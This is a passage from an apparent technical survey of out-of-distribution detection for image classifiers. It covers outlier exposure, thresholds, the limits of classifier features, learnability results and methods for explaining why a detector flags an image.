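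On the larger tests, outlier exposure made detection worse. An ordinary ResNet-50 had an average AUROC of 0.773 under covariate shift and 0.841 on new classes. Training with photographs from Places as outliers lowered these figures to 0.712 and 0.808, and training with web photographs from YFCC15M lowered them to 0.731 and 0.711. Wang and colleagues attribute the earlier success to similarity between the training outliers and the test images. They found the nearest neighbours of small-scale OOD images among the training outliers, and across datasets the benefit shrank as the distance between the outliers and the test images grew.

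Researchers can also tune a detector's settings to the test. The best cap for ReAct, for example, differed from one OOD dataset to another. Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024) point out in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* that several studies split their OOD test images in two and used one half to choose the settings. The reported error rates then apply to a shift that the researchers already had examples of.

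### Detecting new classes and detecting errors

In the table of ImageNet-OOD results, the maximum logit beats softmax at detecting new classes but loses when the detector must also flag the classifier's errors. To explain this, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky split the AUROC by whether the classifier was right about the ID image. If its accuracy is $a$,

$$\text{AUROC} = a\,A_{\text{right}} + (1-a)\,A_{\text{wrong}}$$

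where $A_{\text{right}}$ compares correctly classified ID images with OOD images, and $A_{\text{wrong}}$ does the same for misclassified ones. For softmax, the two values were 0.869 and 0.547. For the maximum logit, they were 0.863 and 0.618. With an accuracy of 78%, this gives 0.798 for softmax and 0.809 for the maximum logit.

The maximum logit is slightly worse at separating new classes from correctly classified photographs. Its gain comes from giving higher scores to misclassified photographs. This counts as an improvement in a test of new-class detection, since those photographs are in-distribution, but a user who wants protection against errors would prefer the detector to flag them.

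Guérin and colleagues define a classifier's scope as the inputs it labels correctly. They tested whether methods that detect OOD images well also detect the classifier's errors well. They paired each of three in-distribution datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a set of house numbers) with nine kinds of OOD images, covering new classes, covariate shifts and adversarial attacks. Testing two networks on each pairing gave 54 scenarios.

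A simulated perfect OOD detector, which used the true in-distribution and OOD labels, still let through more than 7% of the classifier's errors in most of the scenarios with new classes. All of these errors were on in-distribution images. The detector let through a larger share of errors under covariate shift and adversarial attack, where it also rejected many correct predictions.

A perfect OOD detector misses a larger share of a classifier's errors when OOD images are rare, because it catches only the errors on OOD images. Suppose a classifier mislabels 7% of familiar images and every image from a new class. In a test with 10,000 images of each kind, it makes 700 errors on familiar images and 10,000 on new-class images, so the detector misses 6.5% of the errors. With 9,900 familiar images and 100 from new classes, the classifier makes 693 errors on familiar images and 100 on new-class images,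 so the detector misses 87% of them.

Guérin and colleagues then compared six real detectors and found that they ranked differently on OOD detection and error detection. Outside-the-Box, which flags an image if its features lie outside boxes drawn around the training features, caught the largest share of errors but had no similar lead on OOD images. ReAct's advantage was clearest in error detection. This conflicts with the ImageNet-OOD results, where ReAct was much worse than softmax at this task. The two studies used different networks and images, and Guérin and colleagues chose each threshold to suit the labelled data, which may have helped ReAct.

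They also improved Outside-the-Box by drawing its boxes without the training images that the classifier gets wrong. A ResNet-34 misclassified only 127 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, but these were often outliers that made the boxes much larger. Excluding such images raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, while the share of flags that were right stayed at about 68%.

### Choosing a threshold

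Choosing a threshold is hard because examples of the images a detector should catch are usually unavailable. Dang and colleagues compared four sets of images for choosing the threshold: familiar images alone, familiar images with examples of the threat the detector would face, familiar images with examples of other threats, and all of these together.

Dang and colleagues first chose the threshold with the highest F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flags that are right) and recall (the share of errors caught). In 116 of 864 experiments, this threshold rejected every test image. This can happen when most of the images used to choose the threshold are errors. If 80% of them are, flagging everything gives a precision of 0.8, a recall of 1 and an F1 score of 0.89, which a more selective threshold may not beat. They tried balancing the numbers of errors and correct predictions,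 and also replacing F1 with the geometric mean of recall and the share of correct predictions accepted. The geometric mean is zero when the detector rejects everything.

If only familiar images are available, one can at least limit the false alarms. Lee, Park and Kang (2026), in *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection*, do this for networks that draw a box around each object and label it. Their method, PLUM, compares the score $S$ of a new box with the scores $r_1, \dots, r_n$ of familiar boxes set aside for reference:

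$$u = \frac{1 + |\{i : r_i \le S\}|}{n+1}$$

The detector flags the box if $u$ is at most $\alpha$. With 99 reference boxes and $\alpha = 0.05$, it flags the new box when its score is among the five lowest of the 100. If the new box is familiar and comes from the same source as the reference boxes, its score is equally likely to take any position in the ranking, so the chance of a false alarm is 5%. This holds for any score and any distribution, provided the new score and the reference scores are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint distribution.

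An overall false-alarm rate of 5% can average over very different rates for different groups of boxes. Scores depend on a box's size and on whether the edge of the image cuts it off, so a single threshold may reject many small boxes and hardly any large ones. With one reference set for all boxes, false-alarm rates on BDD100K driving scenes ranged from 0% to 36.6%, depending on size and edge contact. PLUM ranks each box only against reference boxes of similar size and edge contact, which narrowed the range to 2.6% to 5.8%. Some rates still exceeded 5%, probably because the reference boxes came from the detector's training images and were not fully exchangeable with new ones.

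Ranking within groups also raised the average AUROC on PASCAL-VOC, a set of everyday photographs, from 0.742 to 0.930. It could help with whole images too, for example by comparing night photographs only with other night photographs. But the bound covers only false alarms, so a detector that assigned scores at random would also satisfy it, while missing 95% of the unfamiliar objects.

Lee, Park and Kang also tested whether PLUM responds to the image source by scoring boxes that contained only background. If it does not, the AUROC on these boxes should be about 0.5. The AUROC was within 0.06 of 0.5 for three of the four dataset pairs, but it was 0.735 with PASCAL-VOC as ID and OpenImages as OOD. Some of PLUM's AUROC of 0.945 on objects in this pair may come from differences between the two photo collections.

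### How many flags are right

When OOD images are rare, most of a detector's flags can be false alarms, even if its threshold is accurate. Suppose 100 of 10,000 images are OOD, and the detector accepts 95% of ID images and 60% of OOD images (an FPR@95 of 60%). It flags 495 of the 9,900 ID images and 40 of the OOD images, so only about 7.5% of its 535 flags are correct. The table shows how this share changes with the number of OOD images.

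| OOD images among 10,000 | False alarms | OOD images flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 250 | 2,000 | 89% |
| 1,000 | 450 | 400 | 47% |
| 100 | 495 | 40 | 7.5% |

A better detector has limited benefit if the threshold still flags 5% of ID images. With 9,900 ID and 100 OOD images, a detector that caught every OOD image would still raise 495 false alarms, and 17% of its flags would be right. For half of its flags to be right while catching 40 OOD images, it could flag at most 40 ID images, or 0.4% of them. FPR@95 doesn't show whether a detector can do this, because it measures performance at a much looser threshold.

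Some false alarms are familiar images that the classifier mislabelled, which a person may want to check anyway. Softmax is better than the maximum logit at giving such images low scores. In Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky's tests, softmax separated correctly classified ImageNet-1K photographs from misclassified ones with an AUROC of 0.864, compared with 0.777 for the maximum logit.

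## What a classifier cannot learn about images outside its classes

Some detection errors come from the classifier itself, and cleaner test sets or better thresholds can't correct them. Training a network to separate cats from dogs doesn't require it to learn what separates either animal from an airplane. Li and colleagues argue that detectors built on such a network therefore measure the wrong quantities, rather than the probability that an image came from a different distribution. Scores computed from the logits measure how uncertain the network is about which known label to assign, while feature-based scores measure how far an image's features lie from those of the training images.

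This mismatch would matter little if uncertain labels and distant features reliably indicated unfamiliar images, so Li and colleagues' argument depends on how often they fail to do so.

### Confident mistakes and ambiguous familiar images

Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on three CIFAR-10 classes, airplanes, cats and trucks, and it classified them with 95% accuracy. When they used the Mahalanobis distance to detect dogs, the AUROC was 0.537, barely better than chance. Fur and legs are enough to tell a cat from an airplane or a truck, and dogs have both. When Li and colleagues plotted the two directions in which the features varied most, the dogs almost entirely overlapped with the cats. The plot leaves out the other 510 directions, so another detector might still have separated the two animals using these features.

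A LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, was trained to distinguish cars from trucks and then labelled many dogs "truck". Its confidence on dogs was nearly the same as on real trucks, so no confidence threshold could have separated the dogs from the trucks.

Familiar images can also have uncertain labels. Many ImageNet-1K photographs show objects from several of its classes, and the softmax has to divide the probability between them. Li and colleagues used human annotations to find such photographs, and logit-based scores distinguished them from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only around 0.6. A person might still want to check a flagged photograph with two possible labels, but the flag doesn't mean that the photograph shows anything new.

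On the "striped" pictures in the Textures dataset, every logit-based score performed about as well as chance. This result is weaker evidence because some Textures images contain familiar objects, which a network can be right to recognise confidently. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein found a zebra in one "striped" picture, for example.

### How much of the error is irreducible

To measure how much information the features contain, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier that, unlike real detectors, learns from OOD features as well as ID features. They tested this "oracle" on new images, using ImageNet-1K as ID and ImageNet-OOD, Textures and iNaturalist as OOD. Even the oracle made errors on the harder datasets, and Li and colleagues call the difference between its AUROC and 1 irreducible.

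That term is too strong, because a linear classifier can miss differences that another detector would find. Suppose half of the familiar images cluster at −3 on a single axis and half at 3, while all unfamiliar images lie at 0. A linear classifier can only rank images from left to right or from right to left, so half of the familiar images rank above the unfamiliar ones and half below, which gives an AUROC of 0.5. A nearest-neighbour detector would separate them perfectly without having seen an unfamiliar image. The oracle's error is therefore an upper limit on the error that the features make unavoidable. This limit also applies only to one layer of one trained network, and earlier layers may contain information that the last one has lost.

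In practice, though, when Li and colleagues tested six detectors on networks of increasing size, even the best detector always did worse than the oracle. The largest network, ViT-G/14, is a transformer trained with the DINOv2 method on 142 million images. The oracle's error with this network was still over 5% on ImageNet-OOD. Mislabelled test images probably explain little of this. Rozumnyi and colleagues found that about 1.3% of ImageNet-1K's validation images show unfamiliar objects, which would lower AUROC by less than one percentage point.

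Much of the remaining error comes from features that don't help distinguish in-distribution (ID) from out-of-distribution (OOD) images. Li and colleagues computed the main directions of variation across ID and OOD images together, then kept whichever number of them (32, 64, 128 or 256) gave the Mahalanobis distance the highest AUROC. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average and nearly closed the gap to the oracle for the transformers trained on ImageNet-1K.

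A user couldn't choose the directions this way, because the choice requires examples of the images to be detected. The choice also doesn't carry over to other kinds of images. The 32 directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made the same detector worse on Textures and iNaturalist. The relative Mahalanobis distance and ViM are meant to find useful directions from ID images alone, but with transformers they improved little on the plain Mahalanobis distance or did worse.

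### Testing the usual remedies

Combining the two kinds of score might help if they failed on different images. Li and colleagues put the softmax and Mahalanobis scores on the same scale and added them. The sum worked better than either score on Textures for some networks, but had no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. If an unfamiliar image has the same features as a familiar one, it also has the same logits, so no combination of these scores can separate the two images.

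Outlier exposure, which trains the network to be uncertain about a second collection of images, can make it worse at classifying known classes. Li and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with and without outliers from Tiny ImageNet. The outliers improved the detection of most new classes, though not of handwritten digits. But accuracy on known classes fell by over 10% under covariate shift, which they tested with two photo collections, STL-10 and CINIC-10, and with corrupted CIFAR-10 images. STL-10 and CINIC-10 contain photographs from ImageNet, as does Tiny ImageNet, so the network may have learned to treat that style as a sign of an outlier. This can't explain the loss on the corrupted images, which come from CIFAR-10.

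Adding a reject class trains a network directly to detect images outside its other classes, but which images it rejects depends on the examples used in training. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples for the reject class. The network then rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. Using only two classes of outliers made this an unusually hard test, since Hendrycks and colleagues found that more varied outliers work better. Still, a developer can't collect examples of every kind of object that a self-driving car might meet.

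Bayesian methods keep a probability distribution over the network's weights and measure how much predictions vary across it. Li and colleagues applied one to the final layer of a classifier for airplanes, dogs and trucks. As they added training images, the distribution narrowed and OOD detection got worse, approaching the performance of a single network. This fits their objection that epistemic uncertainty shrinks as the training set grows.

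More training data don't reduce the uncertainty about every weight. If a feature is zero in all training images, its weight has no effect on the training loss, so the uncertainty about that weight stays the same. Predictions for an unfamiliar image that activates the feature would still vary across the weight's plausible values. But this can't help detect dogs that activate the same features as cats.

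### Better density models can be worse detectors

The best way to rank images by how likely they are to be unfamiliar is to use the ratio of their density under the unfamiliar distribution to their density under the familiar one. A model of the density of familiar images avoids the problems of classifiers because it doesn't use class labels, but it estimates only the denominator of this ratio.

Li and colleagues illustrate the difference with familiar values that follow a bell curve around 0 and unfamiliar values that follow one around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. Scoring values by their true familiar density gives an AUROC of 0.855, because this score treats −2 and 2 as equally unusual. A bell curve centred far to the left describes the familiar data very poorly, but scoring by its density raises the AUROC to 0.921 because it ranks lower values as more familiar. No score can do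 better, because the ratio of unfamiliar to familiar density increases steadily from left to right.

Li and colleagues found a similar effect with a ResNet-50's features. They used the Mahalanobis detector's Gaussians as a density model and gradually replaced the covariance with one that treats all directions alike. The model fitted familiar images progressively worse, but its AUROC on ImageNet-OOD rose at every step. Beyond a certain point, flows trained on celebrity faces also became worse at detecting CIFAR-10 images even as they modelled faces better. A diffusion model trained on ImageNet-1K detected iNaturalist images reasonably well but failed badly on Textures. It often reconstructed texture images accurately from noisy copies, though it had never trained on them.

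*Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) instead argues that generative models assign high densities to unfamiliar images because they estimate density poorly. But the experiments with features and faces suggest that improving an imperfect model's estimates doesn't necessarily make it a better detector.

Testing for typicality instead of high density also requires choosing what to measure. In the 3,072-dimensional Gaussian discussed earlier, the origin has an unusual distance from the centre, zero, when the typical distance is about 55. But the average of its coordinates is also zero, which is ordinary. A point whose coordinates are all 1 has an ordinary distance but an extremely unusual average. Li and colleagues conclude that the right measure depends on which differences the user cares about.

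### Missing familiar features

The familiarity hypothesis is a simple explanation for why classifiers detect some new objects and not others. It holds that the maximum logit works mainly because new objects lack familiar features, not because the network responds to anything new in them. An image of a fish activates few of the features that support "cat" or "dog", so both logits are low.

In the paper that proposed the hypothesis, a DenseNet trained on six of CIFAR-10's classes had, on average, about ten features with values above 1 for images of those classes, compared with six for images of the other four. In a second experiment, the objects in photographs were blurred to find which features depended on them. Across 857 images of new classes, nearly all the variation in the maximum logit came from features that an object normally activates and that count in favour of a class.

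If the hypothesis is right, a cat half hidden behind a sofa may cause a false alarm because some familiar features are missing. A photograph of a cat beside an unknown animal may go undetected because the cat supplies all the features the score depends on. The flying fox in front of oranges, which a vision transformer accepted because it recognised the oranges, fits this prediction. A new class that closely resembles a known one also lacks few of the familiar features. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) calls the resulting confident mistakes the "familiarity trap".

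Missing features can't be the whole explanation, however. Sun, Guo and Li found that some features were abnormally large on unfamiliar images from iNaturalist, and capping them improved detection.

Some detectors try to use new features as well as familiar ones. *Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) reports that scores based only on familiar features consistently miss anomalies whose distinguishing features the pretrained network captures poorly. It proposes treating whatever the model can't explain as further evidence of an anomaly, and reports fewer misses. *COSTARR* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) looks for information that the final layer discards. For example, a feature of 8 with a weight of 0.01 adds only 0.08 to a logit, however unusual the feature is. The COSTARR detector uses both the original features and the features multiplied by their weights, and the paper reports significantly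 better results than earlier methods on several architectures. Using both could reduce the error from badly used features, but it can't restore a difference that the features don't contain.

### When OOD detection is learnable

Experiments can't show whether a detector not yet invented would avoid these failures. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, therefore asked when any algorithm could learn to detect OOD images from ID images alone. The algorithm receives a sample of ID images and chooses a detector from a fixed set, such as all the detectors that a network of a given size can compute. OOD detection is learnable for a family of ID and OOD distributions if, as the sample grows, some algorithm's expected error approaches the lowest possible in that set. It must do so at a guaranteed rate that is the same for every pair of distributions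 in the family.

If the family includes all possible distributions, OOD detection is not learnable, because in some cases the ID and OOD distributions overlap. Suppose the same blurred photograph could come from either distribution. A detector that accepts everything makes no errors on ID images, and one that flags everything makes no errors on OOD images, but no detector can avoid both kinds of error. The best compromise depends on the OOD distribution and on how common OOD images are, and a detector can't learn either from the ID sample.

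Ruling out overlap is not enough. Fang and colleagues prove that learning still fails under three conditions:

- The set of detectors has a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that its detectors can label in every possible way.
- For every input, at least one detector in the set would flag it.
- There is no limit on how many inputs a detector may accept.

Ordinary networks generally satisfy the first two conditions. The third fails if only finitely many inputs exist. Fang and colleagues show that, in that case, a large enough fully connected network makes OOD detection learnable, provided the ID and OOD data do not overlap. Digital images are finite in number, but this helps little in practice because there are about $10^{7398}$ possible colour images of 32 by 32 pixels. An algorithm could satisfy the theorem by memorising every ID image and flagging everything else,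 but nobody could collect enough ID images to do this.

Fang and colleagues also identify families for which learning is possible. In one, the ID and OOD distributions together fill a known region with neither very high nor very low density, and some detector in the set makes no errors. Any part of the region that contains no familiar images must then be OOD. They prove similar results for AUROC. They leave open when detection is feasible for near-OOD images, which may overlap with familiar ones.

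### Restricting the possible shifts

Zhang and colleagues proved that no method can guarantee better-than-chance detection without assumptions about which OOD distributions matter. For any score, an OOD source could produce only images with high scores. The theorem doesn't imply that such a source is likely to exist, so a detector can still be useful without a guarantee.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, suggest that detectors work in practice because real data have helpful properties. They relax the definition of learnability by letting the required number of images depend on the distribution. Even under this definition, a lack of overlap between in-distribution and OOD images is not enough to make detection learnable, but several further assumptions are.

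One assumption is that a gap of at least $\tau$ separates every ID image from every OOD image. A detector can then accept anything within $\tau$ of a training image and flag the rest. It never accepts an OOD image, and its false alarms become rarer as the training set grows. This is the nearest-neighbour detector with $k = 1$, so the theory supports a method already in use. Another assumption is that the ID images fill a convex region, which contains every point on a straight line between two of its members, and have a density there. The detector can then accept everything that lies between training images. This is less useful for photographs, because new images almost never lie between the training images, according to evidence cited by Guérin and colleagues.

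The gap assumption is plausible only in a suitable representation. The network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks probably doesn't provide one, since its features for dogs overlapped with those for cats. Garov and Chaudhuri's guarantee therefore doesn't refute Li and colleagues' objection that nothing in training on the known classes alone pushes a network to create the gap.

### Larger pretraining and image-text models

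Training on more varied images can lead a network to learn such differences. Li and colleagues accept that it generally improves detection. The table shows the FPR@95 of the maximum softmax probability for some of their networks, with ImageNet-1K as the in-distribution dataset. CLIP trains a network to match images with their captions.

| Network | ImageNet-OOD | Textures |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 83.2% | 71.0% |
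| ResNet-50 | 77.4% | 66.2% |
| ConvNeXt V2-L | 69.6% | 55.1% |
| ViT-L/14, CLIP | 68.6% | 54.3% |
| ViT-G/14, DINOv2 | 56.2% | 48.0% |

The best of these networks still accepted more than half of the ImageNet-OOD images as familiar. Averaged over 14 networks and three OOD datasets, the detector accepted 66.5% of unfamiliar images while flagging 5% of familiar ones. More recent networks have not solved the hardest cases either. With DINOv3-7B, the best detector accepted most of the mislabelled photographs that Rozumnyi and colleagues collected in 2026.

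Image-text models also change what counts as OOD. A user can turn CLIP into a classifier of cats and dogs by giving it the names "cat" and "dog", with no further training. CLIP has probably seen many airplanes, so it makes little sense to call an airplane OOD because it was absent from training. Researchers instead call an image OOD if it belongs to none of the classes the user has named, a definition described in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (Miyai, Yang and colleagues, 2024).

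This answers part of Li and colleagues' objection, because matching captions rewards a network for separating airplanes from cats. But a score based only on the named classes still measures how well an image fits those names. If the names are "airplane", "cat" and "truck", a dog will probably match "cat" best, and the detector has to reject that match as too weak. Miyai and colleagues report that some older tests, in which a single class or dataset is normal, have become too easy, with results around 99%. Researchers have therefore started dividing ImageNet's classes into known and unknown.

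Large pretraining sets also make test results harder to interpret. Li and colleagues compared 54 networks and found that OOD detection generally improved with classification accuracy, but above about 75% accuracy it depended more on the pretraining data. Some of the best networks were pretrained on ImageNet-21K before their final training on ImageNet-1K, and their AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was much higher than that of equally accurate networks. ImageNet-OOD consists of images from ImageNet-21K, so these networks had already been trained on the supposedly unfamiliar classes.

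## Explaining why an image was flagged

If a detector flags a photograph of a road sign, the operator learns only that the detection score was too low. The cause might be a sticker, fog, a foreign sign or a faulty camera, and each needs a different response.

Many methods explain why a classifier chose a label, but an explanation of the label need not explain the flag. Suppose a classifier for "stop" and "yield" signs uses two features, $h_1$ for an octagonal outline and $h_2$ for clean, flat paint, and computes

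$$z_{\text{stop}} = h_2 + h_1, \qquad z_{\text{yield}} = h_2 - h_1$$

A clean stop sign with an outline feature of 4 and a paint feature of 5 gets logits of 9 and 1. A stop sign covered in stickers might have features of 4 and 0 and get logits of 4 and −4. The probability of "stop" is 0.9997 for both, but the energy score falls from 9 to 4. An accurate explanation of the label would identify the outline, which is the same in both images, even though the second image is flagged entirely because of its paint.

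*A Survey on Explainable Anomaly Detection* (Li, Zhu and van Leeuwen, 2023) distinguishes what the user wants to find, what the detector responds to and what the explanation method reports. In its example, a bank wants to find fraud, and its detector flags unusually large payments and payments from new places. An explanation method might then give a plausible but wrong reason for the flag, such as that the payment happened at midnight. If an expert found the anomaly without a detector, an explanation method can only describe how the item differs from the rest of the data.

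Most explanations of image detectors use attribution maps or concepts. An attribution map is a heatmap showing how much each region of the image contributed to a score. A concept is a property a person can name, such as stripes or a wheel, that the network represents as a direction or pattern in its features.

### Where the anomaly is

The most direct way to get a map is to build the detector so that its score is a sum over regions. Fully convolutional data description (FCDD), introduced by Liznerski and colleagues in 2021, does this for one-class detection. Deep SVDD measures a single distance for the whole image, whereas FCDD measures how far each position in the convolutional network's output grid deviates from normal. These deviations add up exactly to the score, and the grid, enlarged to the size of the image, gives the map. A scratch on a metal part should appear as a small bright spot.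 However, each grid position depends on a larger area of the image, so the map can't show which pixels in that area mattered.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works on existing networks. It starts from the output and distributes it backwards through the layers, giving each unit a share according to its contribution, until every pixel has a share. Many anomaly detectors aren't neural networks, so Ruff and colleagues first rewrite them as equivalent ones. One example is kernel density estimation (KDE), which assigns a high density to images close to the $n$ training images $x_i$:

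$$f(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{-\gamma \lVert x - x_i\rVert^2}$$

The constant $\gamma$ sets how quickly the influence of a training image fades with distance. The anomaly score $-\log f(x)$, which is high for unusual images, equals the output of a network with two layers:

$$h_i = \gamma\lVert x - x_i\rVert^2 + \log n, \qquad -\log f(x) = -\log \sum_i e^{-h_i}$$

The second layer is a soft minimum, so the nearest training images dominate it. LRP passes the score back to those images and then to the pixels that contribute most to the distance. If three pixels differ from the nearest training image by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, their squared differences are 0.01, 0.04 and 0.81, and the third pixel receives 94% of the score.

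In *Heatmap-based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Hornauer and Belagiannis (2022) instead train a second network, a decoder, to draw the map. Training requires a collection of outlier images. For each outlier, they take the class the classifier predicts and find the training image of that class with the most similar features. The pixel-by-pixel difference between the two images becomes the outlier's target map, and the target for a familiar image is zero everywhere. The decoder learns to produce these maps from the classifier's features and predicted class. The average strength of a map also serves as a score for detecting unfamiliar images.

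For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on six OOD datasets, this score had an average FPR@95 of 15.4%, compared with 38.0% for energy. On CIFAR-100, its FPR@95 was 52.7%, versus 67.8% for ReAct, the best competitor. The decoder had an advantage because it was trained on 10,000 outliers, while energy and ReAct used none.

These maps can detect unfamiliar images well and still explain them poorly. A target map shows every difference from one training image, including harmless ones. If a fox stands on the left of a picture and the nearest training image has a dog on the right, the map will mark both places. The decoder also works from the classifier's second-to-last layer. In a ResNet, average pooling has by then removed most of the information about position, so where the decoder places things depends largely on its training data. In Hornauer and Belagiannis's examples of landscapes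 and textures, the maps respond across the whole image. In an example that is easier to interpret, they brightened a photograph of a horse by a factor of 2.5, and the map marked most of the picture as unfamiliar but not the horse's head. They did not measure how often the maps mark the right region.

### Detectors that are right for the wrong reason

Maps can reveal that a detector with excellent test results relies on something irrelevant. Researchers call this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading his master's unintended reactions. Ruff and Kauffmann's review gives two examples based on LRP.

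In one experiment, Ruff and colleagues used handwritten digits from MNIST-C, a test set of corrupted images, with the pixels inverted in two vertical stripes. KDE, an autoencoder and a deep one-class network all separated these images from ordinary digits perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, but their explanation maps for a striped "1" differed. The KDE map marked the stripes and parts of the digit. The autoencoder's map was similar but also marked the corners of the image, and the one-class network's map mostly marked vertical edges. The perfect scores on stripes are therefore weak evidence of how each detector would handle a different defect.

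The second example uses photographs of wood from MVTec AD. KDE had the highest AUROC of nine detectors, 0.947, compared with 0.916 for the deep one-class network. This was surprising because KDE compares raw pixels. On a photograph with a liquid stain, the map for KDE marked the wood's vertical grain instead of the stain, and maps for other photographs showed the same discrepancy. The defective pieces in the test set apparently happened to have grain that KDE scored as unusual, so KDE might miss a stain on a board with ordinary grain.

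To make KDE less sensitive to the grain, Ruff and colleagues in effect blurred the photographs horizontally, which smooths out vertical stripes. The AUROC fell to 0.87, which they consider a more realistic estimate of how well the detector would generalise. The fall is evidence, independent of LRP, that KDE had relied on the grain, although blurring may also have hidden some defects. The maps' average cosine similarity to maps of the true defects rose only slightly, from 0.34 to 0.38, where 1 would be a perfect match. Other possible remedies are to collect normal boards with unusual grain and defective ones with ordinary grain, to use a more flexible model, or to combine several detectors.

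### Why a plausible map may be unfaithful

A map is plausible if it marks what a person would expect, and faithful if it marks what determined the score. These can conflict. In the wood example, a map of KDE's score that marked the stain would match the annotated defect but hide the detector's reliance on the grain. Comparing maps with annotated defects therefore tests the detector and the explanation method together, and either may cause a poor match.

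A method can also miss a real cause. Some maps use the gradient, which measures how the score responds to tiny changes in each pixel. Suppose a ReAct detector caps a feature at 3, and a sticker raises that feature from 1 to 5. A tiny change to the sticker leaves the capped feature at 3, so the gradient through this feature is zero and the map gives the sticker no weight. But removing the sticker would lower the capped feature from 3 to 1 and change the score.

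Absent features are even harder to show on a map. Ruff and colleagues ask how to explain why a detector trained on handwritten digits flags an all-black image, since the image is anomalous because it contains no digit. If the familiarity hypothesis is right, classifier-based detectors flag many images because familiar features are missing. The map for such an image may mark the background only because the method has to mark some region.

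One test of a map's faithfulness is to cover the region it marks and recompute the score. If that region caused the flag, covering it should raise the score more than covering other regions of the same size. The result also depends on what covers the region, since a grey square is itself unfamiliar and may lower the score, while a realistic filling adds the assumptions of the model that generated it. Li, Zhu and van Leeuwen list fidelity among the properties of a good explanation method, along with accuracy, comprehensibility and the ability to handle large datasets, but they find no consensus on what makes such a method good.

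### Which property is unusual

A map might mark a dog's coat without showing whether its colour, texture or shape mattered. In *Concept-based Explanations for Out-of-Distribution Detectors*, Choi, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) try to supply this detail using concepts. They split a trained classifier at one of its convolutional layers and look for a small set of directions in that layer's features, each representing a concept. An image's concept score measures how strongly its features point in one of these directions. A second network approximates the original features from the concept scores alone, and the classifier and detector run on the approximation.

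If the concepts capture what the detector uses, it should work almost as well on the rebuilt features as on the originals. Choi and colleagues measure this by detection completeness:

$$\frac{\text{AUROC}_{\text{concepts}} - 0.5}{\text{AUROC}_{\text{original}} - 0.5}$$

If the AUROC is 0.90 with the original features and 0.80 with the rebuilt ones, the completeness is 0.30/0.40 = 0.75. A second measure, concept separability, compares accepted images with flagged ones. For a single concept, it is the squared gap between the average scores of the two groups, divided by the variation within them. A concept without a clear gap wouldn't help an operator see why one image was accepted and another was flagged.

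The search for directions rewards both properties, as well as keeping each image's detection score nearly unchanged. This last condition matters because two detectors can have the same AUROC but flag different images. The search uses both familiar and OOD images but doesn't need concept labels. People name each direction afterward by looking at the image patches that match it.

Choi and colleagues tested the method with an Inception-V3 network trained on 50 kinds of animals. They used COCO photographs as OOD images during the search. The table gives results for photographs of places. "Classifier concepts" come from an earlier method that considers only the labels. Classification completeness is the equivalent measure for the classifier's accuracy.

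| Detector | Classifier concepts, classification completeness | Classifier concepts, detection completeness | Detector concepts, detection completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.977 | 0.774 | 0.960 |
| ODIN | 0.977 | 0.742 | 0.973 |
| Generalized ODIN | 0.988 | 0.769 | 0.971 |
| Energy | 0.977 | 0.671 | 0.943 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.990 | 0.715 | 0.961 |

Concepts that almost fully account for the labels leave out much of what the detectors use, especially in the case of the energy detector. Likewise, in the stop sign example, the paint affected the flag but not the label. Rewarding separability may have a drawback, because it favours concepts that make the detector's decisions look clear-cut. Adding this reward lowered completeness from 0.965 to 0.943 for the energy detector, but raised it for the other four.

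Choi and colleagues use Shapley values to find the most important concepts for a class. A concept's Shapley value is the average amount it adds to completeness over all combinations of the other concepts. Suppose "fur" alone gives a completeness of 0.6, "dog face" alone gives 0.5 and both together give 0.9. "Fur" adds 0.6 when it is added first and 0.4 when it is added second, so its value is 0.5. The same calculation gives "dog face" a value of 0.4.

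For images that the network labelled "collie", the energy detector's top two concepts looked like furry dog skin and an oval dog face. An operator can compare an image's concept scores with the average for accepted collies. In one case, the detector accepted a photograph from the places dataset, which counted as a miss. The photograph did show furry dog skin, and its score for that concept was as high as a typical collie's. The detector's mistake therefore seems understandable, and the test may also be at fault, as with the familiar objects that Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein found in other OOD datasets.

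Another approach is to train the detector to recognise named concepts from the start. A concept-bottleneck model first predicts properties such as "black wing" and then bases its output on them, so an expert can correct a wrong property. *Transparent Anomaly Detection via Concept-based Explanations* (Sevyeri, Sheth and colleagues, 2023) adapts this idea in a detector called ACE. ACE trains only on images of normal objects, each labelled with the concepts present. It applies up to 72 transformations to every image and learns features that cluster the transformed images by transformation. A new image looks anomalous if its transformed versions don't fall into the right clusters. The same network also predicts the concepts.

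Adding concepts changed detection only slightly. With one class as normal and the others as anomalies, the average AUROC rose from 0.667 to 0.676 on bird photographs and from 0.511 to 0.544 on images of tumour tissue. An AUROC of 0.544 is close to chance, so explaining such a detector has little practical value. With a stronger base detector, the AUROC on birds was 0.939 with or without concepts.

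ACE predicted about 90% of the bird concepts correctly, which Sevyeri and colleagues treat as a measure of faithfulness. This accuracy shows that the network recognises concepts such as a black wing, but not that they affected the anomaly score. The concept predictions may also be less reliable on anomalies, because the network learned the concepts only from normal images. Sevyeri and colleagues did not test whether the concepts help people.

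### Compared with what

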